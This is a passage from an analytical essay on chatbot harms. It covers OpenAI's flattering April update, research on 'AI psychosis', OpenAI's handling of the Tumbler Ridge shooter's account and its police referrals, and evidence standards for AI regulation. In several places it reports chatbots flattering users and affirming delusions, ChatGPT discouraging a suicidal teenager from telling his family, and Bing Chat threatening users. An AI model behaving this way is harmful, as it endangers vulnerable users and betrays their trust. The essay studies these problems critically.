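But OpenAI's promise in May was about worries that no test has captured yet, so adding tests can't show how the company treats them. In its October post, OpenAI mentions no launch that it held back because its testers were uneasy. Outsiders can't tell whether that has never happened or the company hasn't announced it. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing, for each launch, whether testers objected, what the company did, and whether the objection proved right. After a few years, those records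 would also show how often testers raise false alarms.

The commercial pressure that favoured the April version has continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the newer, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. This pressure makes a public record of objections more valuable, although none of this shows that anyone overruled a tester.

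### Warnings before there were patients

People at OpenAI worried about vulnerable users before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 the company was selling other developers access to its language model. Its customers included the makers of Replika, an app for creating AI friends. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. This was a strong warning for its time because anyone who doubted Krueger could type in the same questions.

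Some of Krueger's colleagues agreed that Replika was risky, while others thought adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. Krueger later said that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". That seems fair for the risk of people in distress trusting a chatbot too much, but her tests were not about delusions.

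The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned about the mental health risk of chatbots in an August 2023 editorial for the journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. After experimenting with chatbots, he had a "gut feeling" that they could be risky for people prone to delusions, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. *Chatbots and delusions* describes the concern as "merely based on speculation" at the time.

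A gut feeling about something so new deserved little weight, but he also had an argument. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, summarises his argument that a chatbot's conversation seems real and that the technology is so complex that users don't understand it, which leaves room for paranoid explanations.

A company that read the editorial in 2023 could have tested part of this argument in a week. A psychiatrist could have written a few conversations in which a user gradually becomes delusional, and staff could have checked whether the chatbot affirmed the delusions. The company could also have asked its support staff to file complaints about such delusions separately. It would have been unreasonable to restrict the chatbot on the basis of one psychiatrist's speculation, since millions of people used it without apparent trouble.

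OpenAI began studying its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT only in the autumn of 2024, after introducing a more human-sounding voice. It worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to analyse survey answers from more than 4,000 users and follow 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. The voice made no difference, but the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use a chatbot more, so this result justified further research but did not prove harm.

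### From strange emails to an estimate

In March 2025, Altman and other leaders of OpenAI received a burst of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the emails to a few colleagues and asked them to investigate. The writers were delighted with ChatGPT, so a company that looked only at complaints would have missed their emails.

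Relatives were less happy. The mother in Utah complained to the Federal Trade Commission that month, and Østergaard had been hearing from chatbot users and especially their families since 2023. Relatives could see changes in the users that the users themselves couldn't, but only the users knew what ChatGPT had told them.

The emails justified searching ChatGPT conversations for similar exchanges to find out how common they were. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress. The company launched the more flattering version the next month.

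By August the warnings were public. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* describes Anthony Tan, a software developer in Toronto who became convinced during conversations with ChatGPT that he was living in a simulation, and then spent three weeks in a psychiatric ward. Mental health experts agreed that such stories deserved study, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What is ‘AI psychosis’ and how can ChatGPT affect your mental health?* (2025). Østergaard said he was "quite certain" that chatbots could cause delusions, but that his opinion was "quite uninteresting" until somebody tested it. He asked for case reports from clinicians, interviews with patients, and experiments on volunteers.

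An early case report, *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), shows how hard a single case can be to interpret. It describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She recovered in hospital, but her psychosis returned three months later, while she was again using chatbots intensively. The relapse resembles rechallenge, the test that made some of Venning's anecdotes about drugs so convincing. But she had also stopped her antipsychotic medicine and restarted a prescription stimulant, and either change could explain the relapse.

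That August, OpenAI released GPT-5 as the new default model. It validated users less and challenged delusional ideas more. Some users found it cold and said they felt as if they had lost a friend. Their loss counts against the precaution, especially if the old model had never harmed them. In October the company said it would let users choose a friendlier personality.

A company could avoid most of that drawback if it could identify vulnerable users and change the chatbot only for them. But such predictions are difficult even for psychiatrists, who have health records that a chatbot company lacks. Østergaard's research group trained an algorithm on the health records of 24,449 patients to predict who would develop schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. PsyPost's *ChatGPT psychosis* reports that only about 13 of every 100 patients the algorithm labelled high-risk received one of those diagnoses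 within five years.

### More than half a million people

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published its first estimates of what share of its users showed signs of serious trouble. The table applies these estimates to 800 million weekly users. The last column shows how much less often, by clinicians' ratings, the updated GPT-5 gave undesired replies than GPT-4o in a set of deliberately difficult conversations.

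| Possible sign | Share of users in a week | Number of people | Fall in undesired replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 42% |

These groups overlap. OpenAI accepts that its software produces some false alarms, but the post doesn't give an error rate. If the software wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 2,000, those errors would account for 400,000 of the 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania. The clinicians who rated the replies agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so even experts differ somewhat on what makes a good reply.

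The estimates also can't show that ChatGPT harmed anyone. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in about one user in 1,400, but without a figure for similar people who don't use chatbots, nobody can tell whether that is high. The share of people with schizophrenia, about one in 300, isn't directly comparable because many of them would show no sign of it in a week of messages.

Whatever the cause, OpenAI needed to know how its chatbot replied to these people. It could have made an estimate much earlier by reading a sample of conversations, as it did after GPT-5's release.

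### The wave that never came

John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who treats psychosis, told the Harvard Gazette that he expected a wave of patients when he began reading about "AI psychosis", but that it never came (*What to make of 'AI psychosis'?*, 2026). He thinks that news reports often omit medical context, such as a family history of schizophrenia, and that people now apply the term to any psychotic patient who has used AI.

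Torous and two co-authors proposed sorting cases by the chatbot's role. It is a catalyst if it triggers psychosis in someone with no history of it, an amplifier if it makes existing symptoms worse, a co-author if it helps the user develop a story that leads to risky acts, and an object if the delusion is about the chatbot itself. Torous thinks catalyst cases are very rare. A person who is developing schizophrenia may decide that a chatbot has supernatural powers, but will probably still develop the illness if they lose access to it.

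Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* summarises a New York Times report in which more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described their patients' experiences with chatbots, most of them bad. One psychologist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center reported seven patients in a year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI. These accounts can't show how common the problem is, because clinicians with a striking case are more likely to talk to a reporter.

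Two hospital systems searched their records, which avoids some of that selection. In Denmark, Østergaard's group searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Aarhus University's *New research* reports that 38 patients seemed to have suffered harm, most often delusions (11 patients). It also reports that 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for example to understand their symptoms. Østergaard calls the harmful cases the tip of the iceberg because doctors did not routinely ask about chatbots, but helpful cases would have been missed for the same reason.

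Clinicians at Vanderbilt noticed more patients with delusions about AI, then searched the records to count them. Institutions should check hunches from experienced staff in the same way. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports the results, which were published in October 2026. Of 215,712 people who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026, 28 had a psychosis that the researchers linked to chatbot use. The chatbot was an amplifier in 64 per cent of these cases, the object of the delusion in 21 per cent, and rarely a catalyst.

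Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no record of using it. These cases support Torous's comparison with radio and television, which have long featured in people's delusions without anyone concluding that television causes psychosis. But 61 per cent of the patients with chatbot-linked psychosis were in their first episode, compared with 29 per cent of those who only had delusions about AI. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, thinks people in the early stages are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them, so a chatbot that confirms their ideas can do more damage.

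The researchers also note that 24 of the 28 cases appeared after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. This is weaker evidence against GPT-4o than it sounds, because the period after its release made up 23 of the 40 months studied and far more people were using chatbots by then. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, an earlier version of the study, reports that the search term "ChatGPT" matched only about half of the chatbot cases. The study covered one medical centre, and its method for rating cases has not been clinically validated.

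Østergaard and Torous disagree less than the headlines suggest. Østergaard's warning was always about people prone to delusions, and Torous accepts that chatbots can amplify an existing illness. The Vanderbilt study is consistent with both views. Chatbots probably worsen delusions in some people who are already ill or becoming ill. Nobody has shown that they make otherwise healthy people psychotic, and if this happens, it is probably rare.

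### Why the cause is hard to settle

Coincidence alone would produce many alarming stories. If one adult in 4,000 has a first psychotic episode each year, which is plausible, about 200,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would have one each year even if chatbots had no effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. We can't conclude from these cases that crises have become more common.

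Torous's experience is good evidence against a very large effect but hardly any evidence against a small one. If chatbots had doubled the number of new cases of psychosis, emergency departments would have noticed even if nobody mentioned a chatbot. A 1 per cent increase would mean 2,000 more people a year, spread too thinly across the world for any clinic to notice.

Illness can also lead people to chatbots. In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux surveyed young adults and found that those at higher risk of psychosis were more likely to seek emotional support from AI and to treat it as a friend, therapist or partner. The higher-risk group also reported far more delusion-like experiences with it. Because the survey was taken at one time, it can't show whether the illness or the chatbot use came first.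 Lost sleep makes the order even harder to establish, since staying up all night with a chatbot may make someone ill from exhaustion, but the onset of mania can also keep people awake.

Researchers have made more progress on what chatbots write. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) collected the conversations of 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. A sample of volunteers can't show how common the harm is, but the logs show exactly what the chatbots told them. *DelusionEval* (2026) gave newer chatbots 677 excerpts from the transcripts of 18 people who had reported delusional spirals, and checked the replies for 16 kinds of behaviour associated with such spirals. The chatbots still showed these behaviours. *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, published by JAMA Network, tested three versions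 of ChatGPT. All three often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies, although GPT-5 did better than the free product that most people use.

These tests are enough to show that the chatbots need fixing, but they don't measure how the replies affect people, and few studies do. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and one tested chatbots with simulated users.

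AI companies could do much better, because an A/B test that randomly assigns users to versions is already an experiment. If 0.07 per cent of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a week with an ordinary model, a test with about 34,000 users in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate with a more flattering model. Deliberately flattering people to see who becomes ill would be wrong, but a company could count these signs in the tests it runs anyway and stop a test early if they rise. It would still have to check for bias, because delusional people may reveal more to a chatbot that agrees with them.

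### The lawsuits

Courts may have to judge some of these claims before researchers can. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the company then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. By November it faced five wrongful-death suits. More followed in the summer of 2026, including one from a mother whose daughter had used ChatGPT on the night of her suicide (CBS News, *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*). A man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*).

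*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026, and it also lists five new private complaints. Two days later Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three suits in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old. All of these are allegations. The eight state suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so as evidence they are closer to one report than to eight. Private suits filed after so much publicity are weaker evidence of a pattern than the emails and complaints of March 2025, though each may still be true.

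The lawsuits could reveal evidence that outsiders lack, because a court can order a company to hand over chat logs and internal messages about testing. In Raine's case, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family what he was planning. A jury can decide whether a product should ever discourage a user from telling his family, even if it can't settle whether the replies caused Raine's death.

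## When should an AI company pass a warning about a user to the police?

A chatbot company's software and reviewers may see a conversation suggesting that a user is going to hurt somebody. The police don't know the conversation exists, so the company has to decide whether to warn them. OpenAI faced this decision in June 2025 and did not call the police. Eight months later the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia.

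### From the flag to the shooting

OpenAI has confirmed the main events of that June. In her letter to Canada's AI minister, sent 16 days after the shooting, O'Leary wrote that after the automated flag and human review, the company banned the account for breaking its rules. It did not refer the account to the police because, based on what it could see then, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

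The Wall Street Journal reported that the user, who was 17 at the time, had described scenes of gun violence over several days, and that about a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police. Some of them reportedly urged the company to do it.

She also used a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it missed this account. The company found the account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. O'Leary's letter doesn't say when the user opened the second account or what she wrote there, so it is unclear whether it contained a clearer warning than the first.

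On 10 February 2026 she shot and killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five pupils aged 12 and 13 and an education assistant at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School before killing herself. Nine people died, including her. Early counts were higher because officials mistakenly reported that a wounded person had died. Another 27 people needed treatment, two of them for gunshot wounds.

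The victims' families and the province have since filed more than thirty lawsuits alleging that the shooting was preventable. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes suits alleging that staff recommended alerting the police and that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled them. OpenAI denies this.

The allegation goes well beyond what the Journal reported. A dozen people can disagree honestly about whether violent messages are evidence of a plan, and somebody then has to decide. If executives rejected a recommendation because they feared bad publicity, the decision was wrong whatever the user did next. Internal messages from June 2025 should show which account is right, if they are disclosed in the lawsuits.

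### What therapists owe to strangers

Courts have faced a similar question about therapists. In 1969 a student in California told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They questioned him, found him rational and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's supreme court ruled that a therapist who concludes, or should have concluded, that a patient is seriously dangerous to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person.

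Like the therapist, an AI company may be the only one to hear the threat, but in other ways it is much worse placed. The psychologist had met his patient and could work out who the victim would be. OpenAI had only text from someone it had never met, and nothing it has made public suggests that she named a target in the first account. The Tarasoff case also shows that telling the police may not be enough. The officers who spoke to the student saw a calm young man and had no reason of their own to hold him.

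### From planning to risk

OpenAI has loosened its criteria for referring users to the police. In June 2025 it looked for credible and imminent planning. According to O'Leary, its reviewers now consider that a dangerous user may never mention the target, means or timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. She wrote that under this protocol OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

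OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the process in more detail. Trained staff review each flagged conversation in context, along with the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case. A small number of cases then get a deeper investigation that uses "structured criteria". The company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Users can appeal against a ban.

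Looking for risk instead of planning is an improvement, because someone who writes about killing people for days without picking a date has no visible plan but may be more dangerous than someone who types one detailed threat in anger. But the new wording still requires the risk to be imminent, and the shooting came eight months after the ban, so the reviewers may have been right that nothing was imminent in June. If OpenAI would refer the same account today, it must now be reading "imminent" loosely or relying on criteria it hasn't published.

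O'Leary also wrote that the company had begun refining the criteria with experts "several months" earlier, which was probably before the shooting. She doesn't mention anyone rechecking accounts that had narrowly missed the old threshold. An account that a dozen employees had argued over would have been easy to find again. Whenever a company lowers its threshold, it should recheck recent accounts that fell just short of the old one, because some of those users may still be dangerous.

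### More than 200 referrals in three months

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI said it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, and that these were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". That is about one referral for every four million users, based on the 800 million weekly users the company had reported a year earlier.

The announcement gives almost no other details about the 200 referrals. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that it omits the countries and agencies involved, the number of arrests or charges, and the total for any earlier quarter. It also omits how many accounts reviewers considered and decided not to refer. Without that number and some later check on what those users did, nobody can estimate how many attackers the process misses.

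OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. The company has promised to share "meaningful findings" but has not listed the figures it will publish. The most useful figure would be how many referred users the police considered dangerous after investigating them.

To support its statement about disrupting plots, OpenAI linked to news reports of two cases, one about cyberstalking in Florida and the other about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer who had sent ChatGPT violent messages for almost two months. OpenAI told the FBI about the farmer, and the FBI told the Brazilian authorities. InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), which carries the BBC's reporting, says that state police arrested him on 19 June, three days after they received the tip.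 They believed he meant to kill his eight-year-old son by the 20th. At his home they found a noose and four bottles of unidentified substances, and a senior officer said everything the platform had told them proved true.

The farmer denies that he meant to harm his son, and his lawyer says he was only talking nonsense to a chatbot. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and a ban on contacting the boy. By late September prosecutors had not charged him.

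The police were right to move fast, because the messages pointed to a particular child and a date only days away. It is harder to say whether the warning was true, because a noose is better evidence that a man was thinking of suicide than that he was going to commit murder, although the police suspect he planned both. OpenAI may have saved a child's life, but if the man didn't mean what he typed, he lost almost two months of freedom over it. According to Rijo, his lawyer also complains that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. That is a serious gap, because a sentence that reads like a confession can look very different if the chatbot had just suggested writing a story. A company that refers a user to the police should send both sides of the conversation.

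### Why most referrals would be mistaken

Future attackers are so rare that even very good reviewers will mostly refer people who were never going to attack anyone. In an invented example, software flags 10,000 accounts for violent content, and 5 of them belong to future attackers. Reviewers refer 4 of those 5 and only 2 per cent of the rest, but that 2 per cent is about 200 accounts.

| | Future attackers | Everyone else | Total |
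|---|---|---|---|
| **Referred** | 4 | 200 | 204 |
| **Not referred** | 1 | 9,795 | 9,796 |
| **Total** | 5 | 9,995 | 10,000 |

About 200 of the 204 referrals, or 98 per cent, are mistaken. Yet these reviewers are 40 times more likely to refer an attacker than a harmless user, which makes their judgement as informative as the highest worry score from the Mayo Clinic's nurses. For half of their referrals to be right, they would have to refer 4 attackers and only 4 of the 9,995 harmless users. They would then be 2,000 times more likely to refer an attacker, and it is hard to believe that anyone could achieve this by reading chats.

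After a shooting, a company will face pressure to widen its criteria for referral. Suppose the wider criteria lead reviewers to refer all 5 attackers instead of 4, but also 10 per cent of everyone else. Mistaken referrals rise from 200 to about 1,000. Referring the fifth attacker therefore adds about 800 mistaken referrals, compared with an average of 50 for each of the first four.

By the threshold formula, the original policy is worthwhile if a missed attack is more than 50 times as bad as a mistaken referral. The wider policy is worth adopting only if a missed attack is more than 800 times as bad. These figures assume that the police stop every attacker referred to them. If they stop only one in four, the figures rise to 200 and 3,200. A massacre could easily be 200 times as bad as a polite visit from an officer, but whether it is 3,200 times as bad as what happened to the Brazilian farmer,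 if he was innocent, is much less clear. The right threshold for a referral therefore depends heavily on how the police respond, which the company doesn't control.

The total of 204 is close to OpenAI's real one, but that doesn't mean 98 per cent of OpenAI's referrals are mistaken. Its reviewers may see far stronger evidence in the cases they refer, such as a named victim. Some referrals that are mistaken in this strict sense will also do good, because the user turns out to be stalking someone or close to suicide. Similarly, many families who called under Martha's Rule were wrong about the emergency but right that something needed attention.

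### The case against wider reporting

Privacy advocates, among them Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, have argued against making AI companies report more of what they see, partly because they worry about surveillance. A rule about referrals directly affects very few people, but a company can comply with it only by scanning everyone's conversations and having strangers read some of them. A company will also refer too many people if it risks a lawsuit for every attacker it misses but risks nothing by reporting an innocent user.

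OpenAI already scans conversations to enforce its own rules, so a few hundred referrals add little surveillance. But a law requiring every company to scan would extend surveillance to companies that now promise not to read users' messages. And where the government treats criticism as a threat, a referral process built to catch school shooters could also be used to give the police the names of dissidents. That is a good reason for OpenAI to say which countries receive its referrals.

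A second worry is that the police may harm someone in crisis. In June 2020 an officer in Edmundston, New Brunswick, shot and killed Chantel Moore, 26, after going to her home to check that she was all right. Such deaths are rare, but people whose conversations alarm a reviewer are more likely than most to be frightened, suicidal or psychotic when an officer arrives. With 50 mistaken referrals for every true one, even a small risk at each visit adds up.

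Critics also fear that people will stop confiding in chatbots if they think the police may read what they write. A dissenting judge in the Tarasoff case made the same argument about therapy. He thought that patients would hide violent thoughts or avoid treatment, and that the ruling would lead to more violence. Some evidence supports his view. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states before and after they adopted duty-to-warn laws, and estimated in 2014 that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by 5 per cent. This evidence is only suggestive, because states that adopted these laws may have differed in other ways that affected homicide.

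We also don't know how well the finding applies to chatbots. Therapy can make a violent patient less dangerous, so driving him away from it does harm. Nobody has shown that talking to a chatbot has the same effect, and chatbots have often replied badly to delusional people. The worry that people will stop confiding is therefore a weaker objection for chatbots than it was for therapists in 1976, though it would get stronger if chatbots became better at calming people down.

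### Steps short of the police

Many worrying conversations call for something milder than a referral to the police. OpenAI already trains ChatGPT to point distressed users towards local crisis services. According to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026), the company announced in October that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. When a user's recent chats show warning signs, ChatGPT will also be more cautious with information the user could misuse, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

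A company can take these steps on far weaker evidence than a referral needs, because a crime novelist who loses a chat loses very little. But the steps may not protect anyone outside the conversation. The ban in June 2025 closed one account, and the user had another that OpenAI didn't know about. Banning a worrying user can also make things worse, because the company can no longer see whether he is getting closer to violence. If a case is serious enough for a dozen people to argue about, the company should at least set a date to look for the user again.

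An AI company could also tell a relative or friend. OpenAI introduced parental controls in the autumn of 2025 and can alert a parent who has linked accounts with a teenager if reviewers see possible signs of acute distress. In April it was planning a similar feature for adults, who would name a trusted contact in advance. A parent can ask a teenager what is going on without frightening her as much as a police officer would, and can lock up any guns. But a relative may be a potential victim or the person who poses the threat. In Tumbler Ridge, the shooter's mother was one of her first victims, and in Brazil the suspect was the child's father.

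The police can also respond in stages, checking their records before they visit anyone. A violent conversation is more worrying if its author has guns at home, which OpenAI can't check but the police often can. Suppose they check all 204 people in the invented example, and find a recent crisis and access to weapons for 3 of the 4 attackers and 10 of the 200 others. If officers visit only those 13, then 23 per cent of the people they visit are future attackers, compared with 2 per cent if they visit everyone. They would miss one attacker, but they would also avoid visiting 190 harmless people.

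In Tumbler Ridge, such a check would have shown that police had gone to the family's home several times over mental health, most recently in the spring of 2025. Within the two years before the shooting, they had also seized guns there, then returned them after the lawful owner petitioned. OpenAI knew about the violent messages and the police knew about the guns and the crises, but neither could combine the information. This is the best argument for referring such cases even when the chats alone show no plan.

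Record checks would also make the police more likely to visit people who once called them for help in a breakdown than equally dangerous people who never called. A referral could also stay on an innocent person's file for years. The police should delete referrals that come to nothing, and they shouldn't treat a mental health record by itself as a reason to visit.

### What hindsight can show about June 2025

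OpenAI's statement that it would refer the account today is weak evidence that its 2025 decision was unreasonable, because O'Leary wrote the letter with hindsight and while Canadian ministers were pressing the company to promise change.

A fairer test would give the first account's messages to experienced reviewers who don't recognise them, mixed with messages from several hundred other accounts that OpenAI flagged in the same month. If the reviewers picked out her account and only a handful of others, the company probably made a bad mistake. If they picked out a quarter of the accounts, including hers, OpenAI could have caught her only by also referring many harmless people to the police. OpenAI has the records to run this test, and courts or regulators could ask for the results.

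Some of the company's failures don't depend on whether the user later hurt anyone. It should have expected someone banned for violent messages to open another account, but it missed her second one. Its criterion was also flawed, because a person could avoid meeting it by not mentioning when or where she would attack. And if the company considered only calling the police or closing the account, as the public record suggests, it overlooked the option of watching the case for longer.

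### Was it an AI-caused harm?

The employees who wanted to call the police were warning about what the user might do, and nobody has reported that they thought ChatGPT was making her violent. The chats might be evidence of an intention she would have formed anyway, as a diary can be.

ChatGPT may still have contributed. It reportedly gave her information about earlier school shootings, including Columbine. She could have found that elsewhere, and about five months before the attack she joined a web forum for videos of real violence that other mass shooters had used. In October 2026, US authorities arrested a 30-year-old man in Washington state and accused him of helping her plan the attack. According to the criminal complaint, he was in contact with her just after she had killed her family and told her how to start the car. If that is true, he gave her more direct help than ChatGPT is so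 far known to have given. The complete logs of both accounts could change this assessment, particularly if they show the chatbot encouraging her.

The lawsuits also blame OpenAI for not alerting the police, but a referral could have made a difference only if it had led somebody to stop her. It might have given the police a reason to oppose returning the seized guns, which a relative told the Globe and Mail were returned about a month before the shooting. But the police said soon after the attack that they didn't know where the main gun used at the school had come from, so keeping the seized guns might not have prevented it. The police had also known about her crises for years. A referral in June 2025 would probably have made the attack less likely, but nobody can say by how much.

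## Should lawmakers wait for evidence of harm?

OpenAI can loosen its criteria for calling the police and tighten them again a month later. A legislature takes much longer to correct a mistake, and its laws bind even companies whose products nobody has complained about. Lawmakers therefore seem to need better evidence than a company does before they act. But unlike a worried parent, they can force companies to hand over evidence.

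### The evidence dilemma

AI systems improve from month to month, while researchers may need years to learn how those systems affect people. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this an "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Lawmakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm, and the previous edition warned that it could then be too late to reduce that harm.

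Evidence of harm is slow to arrive partly because tests before a launch are a poor guide to what happens after it. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a user's false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests. A lawmaker would have seen no cause for concern in those scores, and OpenAI likewise found none when it tested its April 2025 update.

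Companies also know things about their products that they don't publish. They have little commercial reason to look for harms to other people, especially if a rival might launch first.

### The case for strong evidence first

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent the most powerful AI models from causing catastrophes. He said the state's approach had to be based on "empirical evidence and science". The same month, 17 researchers took a similar position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), arguing that "highly committal policy" should meet "a high evidentiary standard", because a law that passes before anyone understands the risk could do more harm than good.

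They also asked researchers to measure marginal risk, the risk that AI adds beyond existing technology such as search engines. For example, a law that stopped chatbots from describing past school shootings might prevent very little harm, because people can read about them elsewhere.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, who signed that statement, and Sayash Kapoor make a more detailed argument about the most extreme risk, human extinction caused by AI. They say a forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past events, as car insurers do, or by using a reliable model, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts. They argue that neither method works for extinction caused by AI, so forecasters have to guess. In a months-long tournament in 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of it happening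 by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, while half of the professional-standard forecasters put it at 0.38 per cent or less.

People also can't find out whose guesses to trust by checking forecasters' records on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. That forecaster would greatly exaggerate very rare dangers, yet it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show this under a common scoring rule.

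Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development because of estimates of extinction risk. They argue that a state has to justify limits on people's freedom in terms that reasonable people can't simply reject, so the burden of evidence falls on those who want the limits. A reader of their essay replied that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably make extinction more likely. They do give reasons, such as that restrictions would leave fewer people able to do safety research, but no record of similar past events supports those reasons either.

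Their argument is much stronger against a licensing law than against one that only requires a company to report what it knows. It also applies much less to harms like those in the Utah complaint. People have psychotic episodes every day, so researchers could compare the rates among similar people who do and don't use chatbots if somebody collected the figures.

### Why waiting may not produce the evidence

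Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, doubt that anyone will collect enough evidence without a law. Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an explanation of the cause. Researchers also tend to study what is easiest to measure. For instance, they can readily detect a model insulting an ethnic group, but not the subtler associations that affect how it describes people.

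Companies have a reason not to put some evidence in writing. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance warning that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a possible design flaw may later help the other side in a lawsuit. A company that follows such advice will have few records of its employees' warnings, so a lawmaker who asks for evidence will find very little.

Industries have also used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later said, "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues add that five of the 17 researchers behind the 2024 statement had ties to for-profit companies that the statement didn't list. Those ties don't make the argument wrong, but a company's call for more research is weak evidence that more is needed, because the company would probably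 call for it either way.

Green's "always" goes too far. The member of the 1976 swine flu committee who wanted to store the vaccine was also asking to wait for more evidence, and waiting would have spared people the side effects.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules limit how they do it. For example, a ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to pass process rules sooner.

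Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for such rules. Governments could set up institutes to study AI risks, protect whistleblowers, and let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. They could also require developers to register powerful models, commission outside risk assessments, monitor what their models do after release, and report serious incidents. When Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, only the European Union had enacted a duty to report incidents. Brazil had proposed one, while Canada, China, South Korea, the UK and the US had none.

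Under the threshold formula, a process rule needs less evidence than a restriction. Suppose that restricting a type of chatbot would waste 100 units of benefit if the feared harm isn't real and avoid a net loss of 100 if it is. The restriction is then justified only if the harm is more than 50 per cent likely. A reporting rule might waste 1 unit if the harm isn't real and, by revealing it a year sooner, avoid a loss of 20 if it is. That rule is justified if the harm is more than about 5 per cent likely. These numbers are invented, but a reporting rule would need as much evidence as a restriction only if it were very burdensome or nearly useless.

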